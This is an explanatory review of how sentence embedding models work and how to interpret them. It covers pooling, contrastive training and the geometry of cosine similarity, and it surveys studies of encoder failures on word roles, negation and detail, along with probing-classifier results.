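# Interpretability of Sentence Embedding Models

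## What is a sentence embedding, and what would count as explaining one?

A sentence embedding is a fixed-length list of numbers that represents a sentence or short passage. A neural network called an encoder computes the list from the text. Embeddings are useful because texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. A search engine can compute a list for each document in advance, compute another when a query arrives, and return the documents whose lists are closest to the query's. Developers use the same method to classify texts, group them by topic, and find passages for a language model to draw on when it writes an answer.

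EmbeddingGemma 2, an open model that Google published in October 2026, turns any input into 768 numbers, and the largest of Microsoft's Harrier models produces 5,376. Nobody assigned a meaning to any individual number. Research on the interpretability of these models tries to work out what the numbers represent, how the encoder computes them, and why two particular texts come out as similar.

### From text to vector

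The encoder first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up each token's starting vector in a table. At this stage "bank" has the same vector in every text. A transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes information from other tokens into each token's vector, so "bank" near "river" gets a different vector from "bank" near "loan". The last layer outputs the token vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$, one per token.

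A text of twelve tokens now has twelve vectors and a text of forty has forty. Pooling turns them into a single vector $s$, and there are three common ways to do it:

$$s_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} x_t, \qquad s_{\text{first}} = x_1, \qquad s_{\text{last}} = x_n.$$

Mean pooling is the most widespread method because it is simple and does well on practical tasks, according to *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations* (Tehenan, Natarajan and colleagues, 2025). First-token pooling goes back to BERT, a 2018 Google language model that places a special marker at the front of every text. The marker's final vector can serve as a summary of the whole text, but only if attention runs in both directions. In models built to generate text, each token draws only on the tokens before it, so the first token's vector contains nothing about the rest of the sentence and only the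 last token's vector can draw on all of it. Microsoft's *harrier-oss-v1* models are built this way, so they use the last token's vector. Other teams lift the restriction instead. For *EmbeddingGemma 2*, Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues (2026) started from a Gemma 4 language model, switched its attention to run both ways, and averaged the token vectors.

After pooling, some encoders apply a linear map $f$ to change the number of dimensions (EmbeddingGemma 2 goes from 512 to 768). Most then normalise, which means dividing the vector by its own length so that every embedding has length 1:

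$$e = \frac{f(s)}{\lVert f(s) \rVert}.$$

The usual similarity score for two texts $x$ and $y$ is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings:

$$\text{sim}(x,y) = \frac{e_x \cdot e_y}{\lVert e_x \rVert \, \lVert e_y \rVert}.$$

Cosine similarity runs from −1 to 1, and for normalised vectors the denominator is 1, so a plain dot product gives the same number. In NVIDIA's (2026) documentation for its Nemotron-3-Embed-8B model, a question about avoiding pollen in allergy season scores 0.80 against a passage of pollen advice, 0.11 against a passage on eczema, and roughly zero against two snippets of Python code. The order is clearly right, but the output doesn't show why the eczema passage scores 0.11 rather than 0.02 or 0.30.

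### How training arranges the vectors

An encoder acquires its sense of similarity mostly through contrastive training. The developers collect pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question $q_i$ and a passage $p_i$ that answers it, and process them in batches of $B$ pairs. In its basic form the training objective is to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \log \frac{e^{\text{sim}(q_i,\,p_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{B} e^{\text{sim}(q_i,\,p_j)/\tau}}.$$

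The fraction is large when the question is closer to its own passage than to the passages paired with other questions, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly small differences in cosine similarity affect it. Training therefore pulls matching pairs together and pushes the rest apart. Schechter Vera and colleagues used a version that also pushes questions away from each other and adds "hard negatives", passages that resemble a right answer but aren't one, to the denominator.

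Under this objective, the individual numbers in an embedding need not have meanings of their own. Applying the same rotation to every embedding leaves all the cosines unchanged, and therefore the loss. The objective therefore doesn't favour an arrangement in which the seventeenth number tracks, say, negation over one in which negation is spread across all 768. Some training recipes do break this symmetry. EmbeddingGemma 2's developers applied their losses to the first 128, 256 and 512 numbers as well as to the full vector, so that users can shorten the vector to save space. This makes the early numbers carry more of the information, but it doesn't give any one of them a particular meaning.

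The current line of models begins with Sentence-BERT, which Nils Reimers and Iryna Gurevych introduced in 2019. Before it, the accurate way to compare two sentences with BERT was to feed both in together, so comparing every pair among 10,000 sentences took about 50 million runs of the network. Sentence-BERT passes each sentence separately through the same network and pools the output into one vector, so the same task takes 10,000 runs plus quick comparisons between the vectors. Reimers and Gurevych trained it largely on sentence pairs that people had labelled as entailing or contradicting each other. SimCSE, by Tianyu Gao, Xingcheng Yao and Danqi Chen (2021), showed that a contrastive objective can work without labelled pairs. Its unsupervised version puts the same sentence through the encoder twice, with different random parts of the network switched off each time, and treats the two slightly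 different vectors as the matching pair. The other sentences in the batch are the negatives.

Since then developers have replaced BERT with much larger language models, as in Alibaba's Qwen3-Embedding (2025), which is built on Qwen3. Many smaller encoders also learn by distillation, which means copying the vectors of a larger encoder, but contrastive training still seems to matter. When Schechter Vera and colleagues gave an intermediate version of their model more distillation, its average score on a benchmark of images, video and documents stayed at 52.3. A final stage with contrastive training raised it to 55.5 with about the same amount of compute.

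Which models lead depends on the leaderboard, and the most recent standings date from October and November 2026. The best-known leaderboard is MTEB, the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark. Microsoft (2026) reported first place for Harrier on MTEB's multilingual version on April 6. Future AGI's *Best Embedding Models in 2026 on the Live MTEB Leaderboard* shows the 27-billion-parameter Harrier still in first place on October 14, with a score of 74.27, and lists Qwen3-Embedding-8B among the top open models for English. On RTEB, a benchmark for retrieval alone, Oldridge (2026), in *Nemotron 3.5 Embed and Rerank*, reports state-of-the-art results for NVIDIA's newest family as of November 30.

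Small score differences at the top of such tables mean little. *MTEB-BR* (2026) compared 93 models on Brazilian Portuguese and could reliably separate 78.7% of all pairs, but only about 3% of adjacent pairs in the ranking. *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings* (2026) reports that the order also depends heavily on how scores from different tasks are combined.

Leaderboards also don't explain why a model gets its score. For sentence similarity, MTEB reports the rank correlation between a model's cosine similarities for sentence pairs and human ratings of the same pairs, as *Balancing hierarchical representation and quantization* (2026) describes. A high correlation means that the model orders pairs roughly as people do. Its ordering could reflect meaning, or something that usually accompanies meaning, such as shared vocabulary.

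### Word order in two dimensions

A toy example shows where in the encoder some of the interesting work has to happen. Give three words fixed vectors, the same in every sentence (the numbers are invented):

$$\text{dog} = (2,0), \qquad \text{bites} = (0,3), \qquad \text{man} = (1,3).$$

The average for "dog bites man" is $(1,2)$. "Man bites dog" has the same three word vectors in a different order, so its average is also $(1,2)$ and the cosine between the two averages is 1. If a mean-pooled encoder gives these sentences different embeddings, the difference must come from the layers that adjust each word's vector to its context.

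The average reflects word order only when the adjustment depends on which word fills which role, whether it changes the nouns' vectors or the verb's. Suppose that by the last layer the network has added a fixed vector $a$ to the word for the biter and a fixed vector $b$ to the word for the bitten. The token vectors now record who bit whom, but their sum is dog + bites + man + $a$ + $b$ in both sentences, so the averages are still the same. Adding a fixed vector for first, second and third position fails in the same way. But suppose the layers change "dog" to $(2,3)$ when the dog bites and "man" to $(4,3)$ when the man does, and leave the other vectors unchanged. Then the two averages are $(1,3)$ and $(2,2)$, with a cosine of $8/(\sqrt{10}\,\sqrt{8}) \approx 0.89$.

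Transformer layers can make adjustments of this kind, but one has to measure how large they are in a given encoder and how much of them remains after pooling.

### Three things to explain

"Explaining an embedding" can mean at least three different things, and a good answer to one may be no answer to the others.

Explaining a sentence embedding can mean answering any of three questions. The first is what information the vector contains, such as whether one can recover the topic, tense or length of the sentence from the numbers alone. The second is how the encoder produced the vector, including which layers and token vectors put that information there. The third is why a pair of texts got the similarity score it did. Tehenan and colleagues distinguish the first question from the third when they object that methods for dividing up a similarity score explain only the similarity, not the content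 of the embeddings.

An embedding can encode information that barely affects cosine similarity. Suppose a model represents each sentence with two numbers, giving $(10, 0.1)$ for a sentence in the past tense and $(10, -0.1)$ for the same sentence in the present. A small classifier can identify the tense perfectly from the sign of the second number, yet the cosine similarity between the two vectors is 0.9998.

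Scores also need their own kind of explanation, because they depend on two inputs at once. Compare a simple classifier that sits on top of an embedding and labels reviews as positive or negative. Its output is $\sum_k w_k e_k$, where the weights $w_k$ are fixed once training ends, so the $k$-th number contributes $w_k e_k$ and that is the end of it. For two normalised embeddings the similarity is

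$$\text{sim}(x,y) = \sum_k e_{x,k}\, e_{y,k},$$

and here the other text supplies the weights. A value of 0.5 in the first embedding adds 0.2 to the score if the second embedding has 0.4 in that place, and subtracts 0.2 if it has −0.4. How much a feature of one text matters has no answer until someone names the other text.

The same holds for words. With mean pooling, leaving out the linear map and the final division by the vectors' lengths, the score of a text with $n$ tokens against a text with $m$ tokens is

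$$s_x \cdot s_y = \frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m} x_i \cdot y_j,$$

which is a table with one entry for every pair of token vectors.

A standard method still works, up to a point, if we hold the second text fixed, because that text's embedding then acts as the classifier's weights. In this simplified case, the method returns the row totals of the table, one number per word of the first text. A word that adds 0.3 through one partner and loses 0.3 through another gets a total of zero and looks irrelevant, and even a large total doesn't show which words in the other text it came from. For this reason, Opitz, Möller and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation*, distinguish similarity from the problems that LIME and Shapley values usually address. LIME and Shapley values are two popular ways of estimating how much each part of a single input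 mattered to a model's output. They argue that similarity models need second-order methods, which assign contributions to pairs. Token-pair attribution is the main example.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

The lack of reasons matters most where someone has to justify a search result. Opitz and colleagues point out that operators in sensitive fields may have to justify what their system returned, possibly in a legal setting, and that users may want to know why one document was left out as well as why another was returned. A lawyer searching a large archive reads only the top results. If the score tracked shared phrasing more than relevance, the decisive letter may be ranked 900th, and the lawyer would see no sign of the error. The same problem arises in medicine. The model *nemotron 3 embed 8b medical*, which developers can already download, is meant for finding clinical evidence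 and checking scientific claims against published work, where missing a trial could change the conclusion.

In such settings a wrong explanation can do more harm than none, so it helps to distinguish faithful explanations, which match what the model computes, from plausible ones, which people find convincing. An explanation can be either one without being the other. For example, a printout of all 271 million parameters that EmbeddingGemma 2 uses for text, with every multiplication written out, would be entirely faithful, but no one would learn anything from it.

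The opposite case is more dangerous because the explanation looks right. Take the pollen question and its matching passage again, which both contain the word "pollen". Suppose a tool compares the token vectors of the two texts, finds that the two at "pollen" match best, and draws a line between the words. Most readers would accept that as the reason for the high score. But Opitz and colleagues warn that a match between token vectors is not a match between input words, because the layers have already mixed in the context. By the last layer, much of the content of the vector at "pollen" may come from "allergy season". Now suppose that replacing "pollen" in the question with "it" hardly changes the score. (This test is invented, but real tests of faithfulness often change an input and measure the effect.) The line between the two words would then be plausible but not faithful, because the score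 barely depends on the word "pollen" in the question.

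## What does the similarity score respond to, and what does it miss?

Changing one word and measuring the effect on the score, as in the pollen example, can test a single explanation. To learn what similarity scores depend on in general, researchers build many sentence pairs that differ in one known respect and compare their cosines. Any explanation of an encoder has to fit the results. For example, if the score barely changes when subject and object trade places, an explanation that attributes the score to who did what to whom must be wrong.

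### Nouns outweigh verbs

Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *Representation biases in sentence transformers*, generated sentences from templates such as "The [subject] [adverb] [verb] the [object]", so they knew exactly which parts any two sentences shared. They tested MPNet and DistilRoBERTa, two encoders that had learned from about a billion sentence pairs. For comparison they averaged the token vectors of plain BERT, which has had no such training. For each encoder they fitted a regression that predicts a pair's cosine from the parts it shares:

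$$z(\text{sim}) \approx \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{subj}}\,[\text{same subject}] + \beta_{\text{verb}}\,[\text{same verb}] + \dots$$

Each bracket equals 1 if the two sentences share that part and 0 if they don't. The left-hand side is the cosine, measured in standard deviations from the average across pairs, so a coefficient of 2 means sharing the part raises the cosine by two standard deviations.

The simplest set contained 256 sentences like "The cat quickly vanishes." For MPNet, sharing the subject was worth 2.26, the verb 0.74, the adverb 0.33 and the final punctuation mark 0.24. For plain BERT, the subject was worth 1.27, and the punctuation mark (0.84) mattered more than the verb (0.58). Training on sentence pairs apparently made the encoders less sensitive to punctuation, but it also widened the gap between nouns and verbs.

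A second set of 672 sentences included objects. For MPNet, sharing both nouns in the same roles added 2.98 to the similarity score, and sharing them in swapped roles added 2.85. Sharing the verb added 0.73, and sharing the adverb added 0.49. When compared with "The cat quickly chases the dog", "The dog slowly draws the cat" therefore gets 2.85, even though it shares only the nouns and has them in the wrong roles. "The robot quickly chases the tree" describes the same action in the same manner but gets only 1.22.

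The trained encoders distinguished the participants of the main clause from other nouns, but largely discarded the information about which participant did what. When Nikolaev and Padó attached long modifiers to the subject, such as "whose photo was in the papers", sharing the modifier had an effect of 1.01 on MPNet's similarity score, less than half the effect of sharing the two main nouns. In plain BERT, sharing the modifier had a larger effect than sharing both nouns.

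Nikolaev and Padó suspect that the score responds to shared nouns because of the training data, which included Reddit conversations and duplicate questions. People in a conversation tend to keep mentioning the same people and things while what they say about them changes, so shared nouns are a good sign that two texts belong together. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by retraining an encoder on different data. Their templates also contained no synonyms, so the experiment can't distinguish sensitivity to particular words from sensitivity to their meanings.

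### Comparison with human judgements

A high similarity score for "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" is an error only if people judge the sentences to be less similar. *Compositionality and Sentence Meaning* (Fodor, De Deyne and Suzuki, 2024) presents a dataset of such judgements, STS3k, in which 501 people rated 2,800 sentence pairs for similarity on a seven-point scale, with about 20 ratings per pair. Of these pairs, 1,735 are "adversarial", meaning that shared vocabulary is a poor guide to how similar their meanings are. Some swap roles, so that the professor asks the student for help in one sentence and the student asks the professor in the other. Others keep the core of the sentence and add detail, so that a plane crash in the desert becomes a cargo plane crash in the rocky desert near an oasis at night.

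The table gives the rank correlation between each model's scores and the human ratings.

| Model | Ordinary pairs | Adversarial pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Average of fixed word vectors | 0.800 | −0.291 |
| SentBERT (built on MPNet) | 0.866 | 0.145 |
| OpenAI embeddings | 0.890 | 0.184 |
| DefSent | 0.868 | 0.494 |
| VerbNet-CN | 0.652 | 0.647 |

On ordinary pairs, an average of word vectors that ignores word order does nearly as well as the neural encoders, so a model can score well on the usual similarity benchmarks without representing sentence structure. On adversarial pairs, the average does worse than chance because swapping words leaves it unchanged and adding words shifts it, whereas people judged pairs that differed by added detail to be more similar than pairs that differed by swapped words. SentBERT and the OpenAI model showed a milder version of the same pattern.

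Fodor and colleagues built VerbNet-CN without a neural sentence encoder. A parser sorts each sentence's words into roles such as agent, verb and location, and the model averages fixed word vectors within each role. It then compares the two sentences role by role and takes a weighted average, with weights of 3 for the verb, 2 for the main participants and 0.5 for everything else. The researchers corrected the parser's output by hand, so the comparison with automatic encoders isn't quite fair. But it shows that rather crude word vectors can match human judgements on these pairs much better once the roles are known.

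Encoders can learn to distinguish roles. When Fodor and colleagues fine-tuned SentBERT on a random sample of all the pairs, its correlation on the remaining pairs rose to between 0.8 and 0.85. When they trained it only on ordinary pairs, its correlation on the adversarial pairs reached 0.4. Ordinary similarity data evidently does little to teach an encoder to track roles.

### Negation

Fodor and colleagues left out explicit negation. *NevIR* (Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme, 2023) tests negation in search, where missing a "not" can be dangerous. It cites a case in which Google Search took a web page's list of things *not* to do during a seizure and presented it as advice on what to do.

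NevIR consists of 2,556 pairs of paragraphs that are nearly identical except for a negation. In one pair, steel replaced nickel in coins everywhere in the Americas except the United States and Canada, and in the other version it replaced nickel there too. Crowdworkers wrote one query for each paragraph that only that paragraph answers, without using any word that appears in just one of the two. A search model passes only if it ranks the right paragraph first for both queries. For a single-vector retriever with query vectors $q_1, q_2$ and document vectors $d_1, d_2$, this means

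$$q_1 \cdot (d_1 - d_2) > 0 > q_2 \cdot (d_1 - d_2).$$

The difference between the two document vectors has to point towards one query and away from the other. Random guessing achieves this a quarter of the time. A retriever that always prefers the same document scores zero, so a score below 25% means that the model tends to prefer the same document for both queries.

Every single-vector retriever in the study scored well below chance, between 6.8% and 11.1%. Weller and colleagues found that the vectors of the two paragraphs were almost identical. Late-interaction models, which compare the token vectors of the query and document without pooling them first, scored up to 19.7%. Cross-encoders, which read the query and document together, scored up to 50.6%. Three people each tried ten examples and got all of them right.

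Two years later, *Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof et al., 2025) repeated the test with retrievers built on larger language models, most of them from 2023 and 2024. Scores improved, but usually not enough to reach chance. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large got 22.6% and gte-Qwen2-7B got 19.0%. The exception was GritLM-7B, at 39.0%. Its developers trained it to generate text as well as embeddings, which may have helped. Other retrievers built on the same language model did far worse. OpenAI's o3-mini, which read both paragraphs and ranked them, got 77.3%.

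Fine-tuning on NevIR's training examples raised one older single-vector retriever's NevIR score from 11.1% to about 50%. But the version that did best on negation was almost useless for ordinary search, with a ranking score of 0.06 out of 1 on MS MARCO, a standard collection of web queries. A compromise version scored 48.9% on NevIR and 0.20 on MS MARCO. The training also didn't carry over to a second negation test, in which the queries exclude something, such as flowers *other than* tulips. The model seems to have learned patterns specific to one dataset more than it learned negation.

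### Do the encoders of 2025 and 2026 still fail?

*ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026) presents the broadest recent test, which covers both negation and role reversal. Each test item starts with an English sentence and its translation into another language. Software converts the English sentence into a graph of its meaning, makes one change to the graph, and generates a new English sentence from it. The encoder passes if it scores the translation as more similar to the original English sentence than to the altered one, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The table shows accuracy on the FLORES-200 part of the test, averaged over its languages.

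| Encoder | Year | Negation | Roles swapped | Antonym | More general word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual E5-large-instruct | 2024 | 94.5% | 88.2% | 90.4% | 88.9% |
| LaBSE | 2022 | 89.6% | 90.3% | 88.4% | 90.3% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 2025 | 88.0% | 82.1% | 83.6% | 83.3% |
| EmbeddingGemma (300M) | 2025 | 87.1% | 76.5% | 79.8% | 77.5% |
| Jina v5 text small | 2026 | 79.7% | 74.4% | 75.7% | 75.1% |
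| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 2025 | 71.5% | 68.2% | 68.2% | 70.4% |

All these encoders do much better than guessing, but they still make these errors. Negation is now the easiest of the four changes for most of them. Being larger or newer is not enough to solve the problem. LaBSE, trained to find translations among near misses, beats an 8-billion-parameter model that is several years newer. The Qwen3 models still fail even with a written instruction to represent every detail of the text.

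Factors other than sensitivity to meaning also affect the percentages. Many of the languages are rare and the encoders handle them badly, which lowers the averages. But the altered sentences come from a text generator and often differ from the original in more than the intended change. In one role swap, a sentence about tidal forces between galaxies becomes one in which the team is "forcing the dark matter of the galaxy to darken". An encoder could reject this sentence without detecting the role swap.

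Qwen3-Embedding-8B gets 88% on negation here, while similar models fell below chance on NevIR. Part of the difference comes from the scoring, since a model that always prefers the same document gets half of the single comparisons right but none of NevIR's pairs. Length probably matters too. NevIR's paragraphs are about 113 words long, while the original FLORES sentences have a median of 24 tokens. In another part of the test, Michail and colleagues found that accuracy fell by 16% from single sentences to paragraphs, even though the change still affected only one sentence.

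*Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) reports the same effect of length with a different method. It compares each sentence with a negated version and with a lightly altered version that keeps the meaning. A good encoder should place the negated version further from the original. Some encoders separate the two versions clearly, while others give them almost completely overlapping scores, and the separation weakens as sentences get longer. FastText, an older method that works from word vectors, places the negated version closer.

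Similarity scores can miss differences between numbers. In an example from *Dense X Retrieval* (2023), the retriever GTR ranked a passage about Super Bowl 5 first for a question about Super Bowl 50. GTR is an older model, and one example can't establish how often such errors happen.

### Details compete with the overall topic

Retrievers can also miss that a text mentions a particular thing, which is simpler to detect than a negation. In *Dense Retrievers Can Fail on Simple Queries*, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 3,024 short image captions and 404 queries such as "purple flower", and labelled the relevance of every caption to every query. Their main measure, nDCG@10, is 100 when the top ten results are the best possible ones in the best order. People scored 97.8 on a sample. The best model, GTE-7B, scored 86.6, Qwen3-Embedding-8B scored 84.6, and BM25, a classic word-matching method,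 scored 66.5.

The encoders are clearly better than word matching overall, but they can fail on simple queries. For "shoe", a cardboard box with a symbol warning people not to step on it ranked above captions mentioning shoes. "Purple flower" brought up purple butterflies. When a query named a single object, person, place or concept, BM25, a word-matching method, beat the small BGE encoder on 40% of queries and lost on only 28%. On queries with complex conditions, BM25 won on 7% and lost on 73%.

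Xu and colleagues then tried to train the problem away. They had a language model write two kinds of training query for each passage. One kind summarised it, and the other named the individual things in it. The results for BGE, trained on captions, show the trade-off that they call the granularity dilemma:

| Training queries | Captions | Product titles | Video titles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 78.9 | 64.6 | 69.9 |
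| Summaries | 84.6 | 62.5 | 67.5 |
| Keywords | 88.6 | 58.3 | 61.6 |
| Both | 91.8 | 60.2 | 65.2 |

Keyword training helped the encoder find details in captions but made it worse at finding products and videos. Given a query for the Chinese edition of season 2 of the television show *Alone*, the keyword-trained encoder could give too much weight to "season 2" or "Chinese" and too little to the show's name. Xu and colleagues suggest that the encoder learned from the keywords what a passage mentions, but not which mention matters most.

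Some of the loss could come from training on captions and testing on titles. But keyword training on web passages also lowered both title scores, to 60.5 and 63.8, so this can't be the whole explanation. The trade-off is also less strict than the word "dilemma" implies, since training only on summaries written for web passages raised the caption score to 84.7 and lowered the scores on the other two tests by only about one point each.

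### How geometry distorts the score

So far the cosine has served as a neutral measure of how close two embeddings are. But its value also depends on how the whole collection of embeddings lies in space. In many models the vectors crowd into a narrow cone instead of spreading out in all directions, a property known as anisotropy. Suppose each embedding consists of a number $c$ that is the same for every text, followed by a vector of length 1 that carries the content. For two texts with content vectors $u$ and $v$,

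$$\text{sim} = \frac{c^2 + u \cdot v}{c^2 + 1}.$$

With $c = 5$, even texts with exactly opposite content score 0.92. A score of 0.95 means that the contents point in slightly opposite directions ($u \cdot v = -0.3$), so reading it as "nearly the same meaning" is a serious mistake. The ranking of pairs is unaffected here, because the score still rises with $u \cdot v$.

A few dimensions with large values can do more damage, because they can change the ranking. Take four equally common embeddings, $(10, 1)$, $(10, -1)$, $(-10, 1)$ and $(-10, -1)$. The first two agree in one dimension and disagree in the other, and their cosine is 0.98. The first and third also agree in one dimension and disagree in the other, but their cosine is −0.98. Only the first dimension has any real say. The usual remedy is to standardise each dimension across a collection of texts by subtracting its mean $\mu_k$ and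 dividing by its standard deviation $\sigma_k$:

$$e'_k = \frac{e_k - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}.$$

Both cosines are then zero.

Real models show both effects. Nikolaev and Padó cite Li and colleagues (2020), who found anisotropy in BERT-based sentence embeddings, including those of encoders trained on sentence pairs. Fodor and colleagues cite Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), who found that a few dimensions dominate transformer embeddings. Fodor and colleagues standardised the embeddings of every transformer they tested, which improved the match with human ratings. SentBERT's correlation of 0.145 on adversarial pairs already includes that correction, so dominant dimensions can't be the main reason it misses swapped roles.

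The cosine can also be affected by properties that have little to do with meaning, such as word frequency. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (2022) examined vectors of individual words in context. When two uses of a word had the same meaning, each doubling of the word's frequency lowered their predicted cosine by about 0.01, so a word a thousand times as common would score about 0.1 lower. Sentence embeddings may or may not show the same effect.

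Contrastive training works against the narrow cone. The loss for one question can be rewritten so that it contains only differences between cosines:

$$\mathcal{L}_i = \log \sum_{j} e^{(\text{sim}(q_i, p_j) - \text{sim}(q_i, p_i))/\tau}.$$

In the example with $c = 5$, no two cosines can differ by more than 0.077, so at a temperature of 0.05 the right passage can outweigh any wrong one by a factor of at most 4.7. Reducing the shared component makes larger differences possible and allows a lower loss. Gao, Yao and Chen made a version of this argument for SimCSE in 2021. The Nemotron scores quoted earlier also fit it. The pollen question scored roughly zero against Python code, which would be impossible if the embeddings all lay in a very narrow cone.

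### Can cosine values be arbitrary?

Steck and colleagues (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, raised a more basic objection. They studied matrix factorisation, a method common in recommendation systems, which learns one vector $a$ for each user and one vector $b$ for each item so that the dot product $a \cdot b$ predicts what the user will like. Multiplying the $k$-th number of every user vector by some $d_k$ and dividing the $k$-th number of every item vector by the same $d_k$ changes none of the predictions:

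$$\sum_k (d_k a_k)\left(\frac{b_k}{d_k}\right) = \sum_k a_k b_k.$$

Rescaling a dimension changes the cosines between users. Two users with vectors $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ have a cosine of 0. After multiplying the first dimension by 3, the vectors are $(3, 1)$ and $(3, -1)$ and the cosine is 0.8. Multiplying the second dimension by 3 instead gives −0.8. If the training objective has the same value for all three versions, there is no basis in the data for preferring any of the three cosines.

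*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) accepts this result but limits it to models whose training objective and similarity measure don't match. If every embedding has length 1 and training uses the cosine itself, the freedom to rescale disappears. Stretching one dimension and normalising again would change the cosines and therefore the loss. Only the harmless rotations described earlier remain possible. For vectors of length 1, cosine similarity also gives the same ranking as ordinary distance, because

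$$\lVert x - y \rVert^2 = 2 - 2\,\text{sim}(x, y).$$

The reply holds for most of the sentence encoders discussed here, because they are trained on cosines, but those cosines may still not measure similarity of meaning. If sentences that share nouns usually match in the training data, the cosines can be well defined and still give shared nouns too much weight. The contrastive loss also depends only on differences between cosines, not on their absolute level, so a score of 0.8 from one encoder may not mean the same as 0.8 from another.

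## What can a simple classifier read from the vector?

As the earlier tense example showed, an embedding can contain information that cosine similarity barely reflects. Researchers look for such information with a probe, a small model that learns to predict a property of a text from its embedding alone.

### How probing works

To test whether an encoder's vectors record tense, a researcher labels several thousand sentences as past or present and runs them through the encoder, whose parameters stay frozen. The probe learns from most of the resulting vectors and their labels, and the researcher measures its accuracy on the rest. The probe never gets the text itself. In the simplest case it is linear:

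$$P(\text{past} \mid e) = \sigma(w \cdot e + b),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. For an embedding of 768 numbers, such a probe has 769 parameters. It looks for one direction $w$ along which past-tense and present-tense sentences separate. To predict a quantity, such as the number of words, the probe outputs $w \cdot e + b$ directly. A small non-linear probe, usually a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, puts a layer of intermediate units between the embedding and the answer.

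The held-out sentences are essential because embeddings have so many dimensions. With 500 sentences and 768 dimensions, a linear probe can fit almost any labels perfectly, including coin flips. In *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces*, Nedumpozhimana, Kelleher and Thekkekara (2026) report that three models encode derivational relations between words with zero error. Their method joins the vectors of two related words and looks for a linear map that sends every related pair to zero but no unrelated pair. With at most 202 related pairs per derivational relation and at least 600 numbers in each joined vector, such a map would nearly always exist even for random vectors. They report no test on new pairs.

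High accuracy on held-out data means that this kind of probe can recover the property from the vector, at least for sentences like those in the test. It doesn't mean that the encoder or the similarity score uses the property. Finding that out requires removing the property and measuring what changes.

Low accuracy is harder to interpret. In *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) assumed that if no classifier can learn to predict a property from the vector, the vector does not encode it, or at least not in a useful way. But a linear probe can fail on a property that is encoded. Suppose the embeddings of sentences with a negation are $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, and those of sentences without one are $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$. No straight line separates the two groups, so a linear probe gets at most three of the four right.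 Yet the product of the two coordinates, $e_1 e_2$, is $1$ for every sentence with a negation and $-1$ for every sentence without one.

Even so, linear probes are a good place to start. Rotating all embeddings leaves their cosines unchanged, so a conclusion about what they contain shouldn't depend on the rotation. A linear probe gives the same output after any rotation $R$ if its weights are rotated too, because $w \cdot e = (Rw) \cdot (Re)$, while a rule restricted to the seventeenth number can't be adjusted this way. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, prove a stronger result for the final layer of language models, where the representations of two models with identical outputs can differ by any invertible linear map plus a shift. The only families of probes that are stable under all such changes and have a fixed number of adjustable coefficients are the polynomials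 up to some degree. Linear probes have degree 1, and the product $e_1 e_2$ has degree 2.

### The early probes

Adi and colleagues used sentences from Wikipedia to test three basic properties: a sentence's length, the words it contains, and their order. They compared averages of fixed word vectors with the output of a recurrent network trained to read a sentence word by word and reproduce it.

For length, the probe had to choose among eight ranges, and always choosing the most common one gave 20.1% accuracy. It reached between 82% and 87% on the recurrent network's vectors when they had enough dimensions. But it also reached between 45% and 65% on the averages, which was a surprise, since averaging divides by the number of words. The explanation lies in the length of the vector. If the entries of each word vector behave like independent random numbers with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$,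 the average of $n$ such vectors with $k$ dimensions satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert s \rVert^2 = \frac{k\sigma^2}{n},$$

so making a sentence four times as long roughly halves its vector. When Adi and colleagues replaced every word with a random one, accuracy fell only slightly, as this explanation predicts. Encoders that normalise their embeddings discard this particular clue.

For word order, the probe received the sentence vector and the vectors of two words from the sentence, and had to decide which word came first. It got 91% right with the largest recurrent network and 70% with the averages, which contain no information about order. Adi and colleagues then gave the probe only the two word vectors. Its accuracy was only about three points lower than with the averages, so the probe given the averages had mostly learned which words tend to come early in English sentences.

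Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single vector*, extended the approach to ten tasks, each with 100,000 training sentences and 10,000 test sentences. They tried to prevent classifiers from relying on shortcuts. Deeply nested sentences tend to be long, so they sampled sentences so that depth and length were not correlated. In the tense task, no main verb form appeared in both the training and the test data. In the "odd word out" task, which asks whether a noun or verb has been replaced, the replacement formed pairs with its neighboring words that were about as common as the original pairs.

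The table shows the accuracy of an MLP probe on averaged word vectors, on an untrained recurrent network, and on the same network after training to translate English into French.

| Task | Guessing | Averaged words | Untrained network | Translation network | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | 20.0 | 66.6 | 73.3 | 80.1 | 100 |
| Which of 1,000 words occurs | 0.5 | 91.6 | 88.8 | 58.3 | 100 |
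| Depth of the parse tree | 17.9 | 37.1 | 46.2 | 51.7 | 84.0 |
| Top-level phrase pattern | 5.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 | 81.9 | 84.0 |
| Two neighbouring words swapped | 50.0 | 50.8 | 70.6 | 73.7 | 98.0 |
| Tense of the main verb | 50.0 | 89.1 | 89.2 | 89.5 | 85.0 |
| Subject singular or plural | 50.0 | 82.1 | 85.8 | 90.3 | 88.0 |
| Object singular or plural | 50.0 | 79.8 | 81.9 | 89.1 | 86.5 |
| Odd word out | 50.0 | 54.2 | 73.3 | 73.2 | 81.2 |
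| Two clauses in swapped order | 50.0 | 54.8 | 68.3 | 75.4 | 85.0 |

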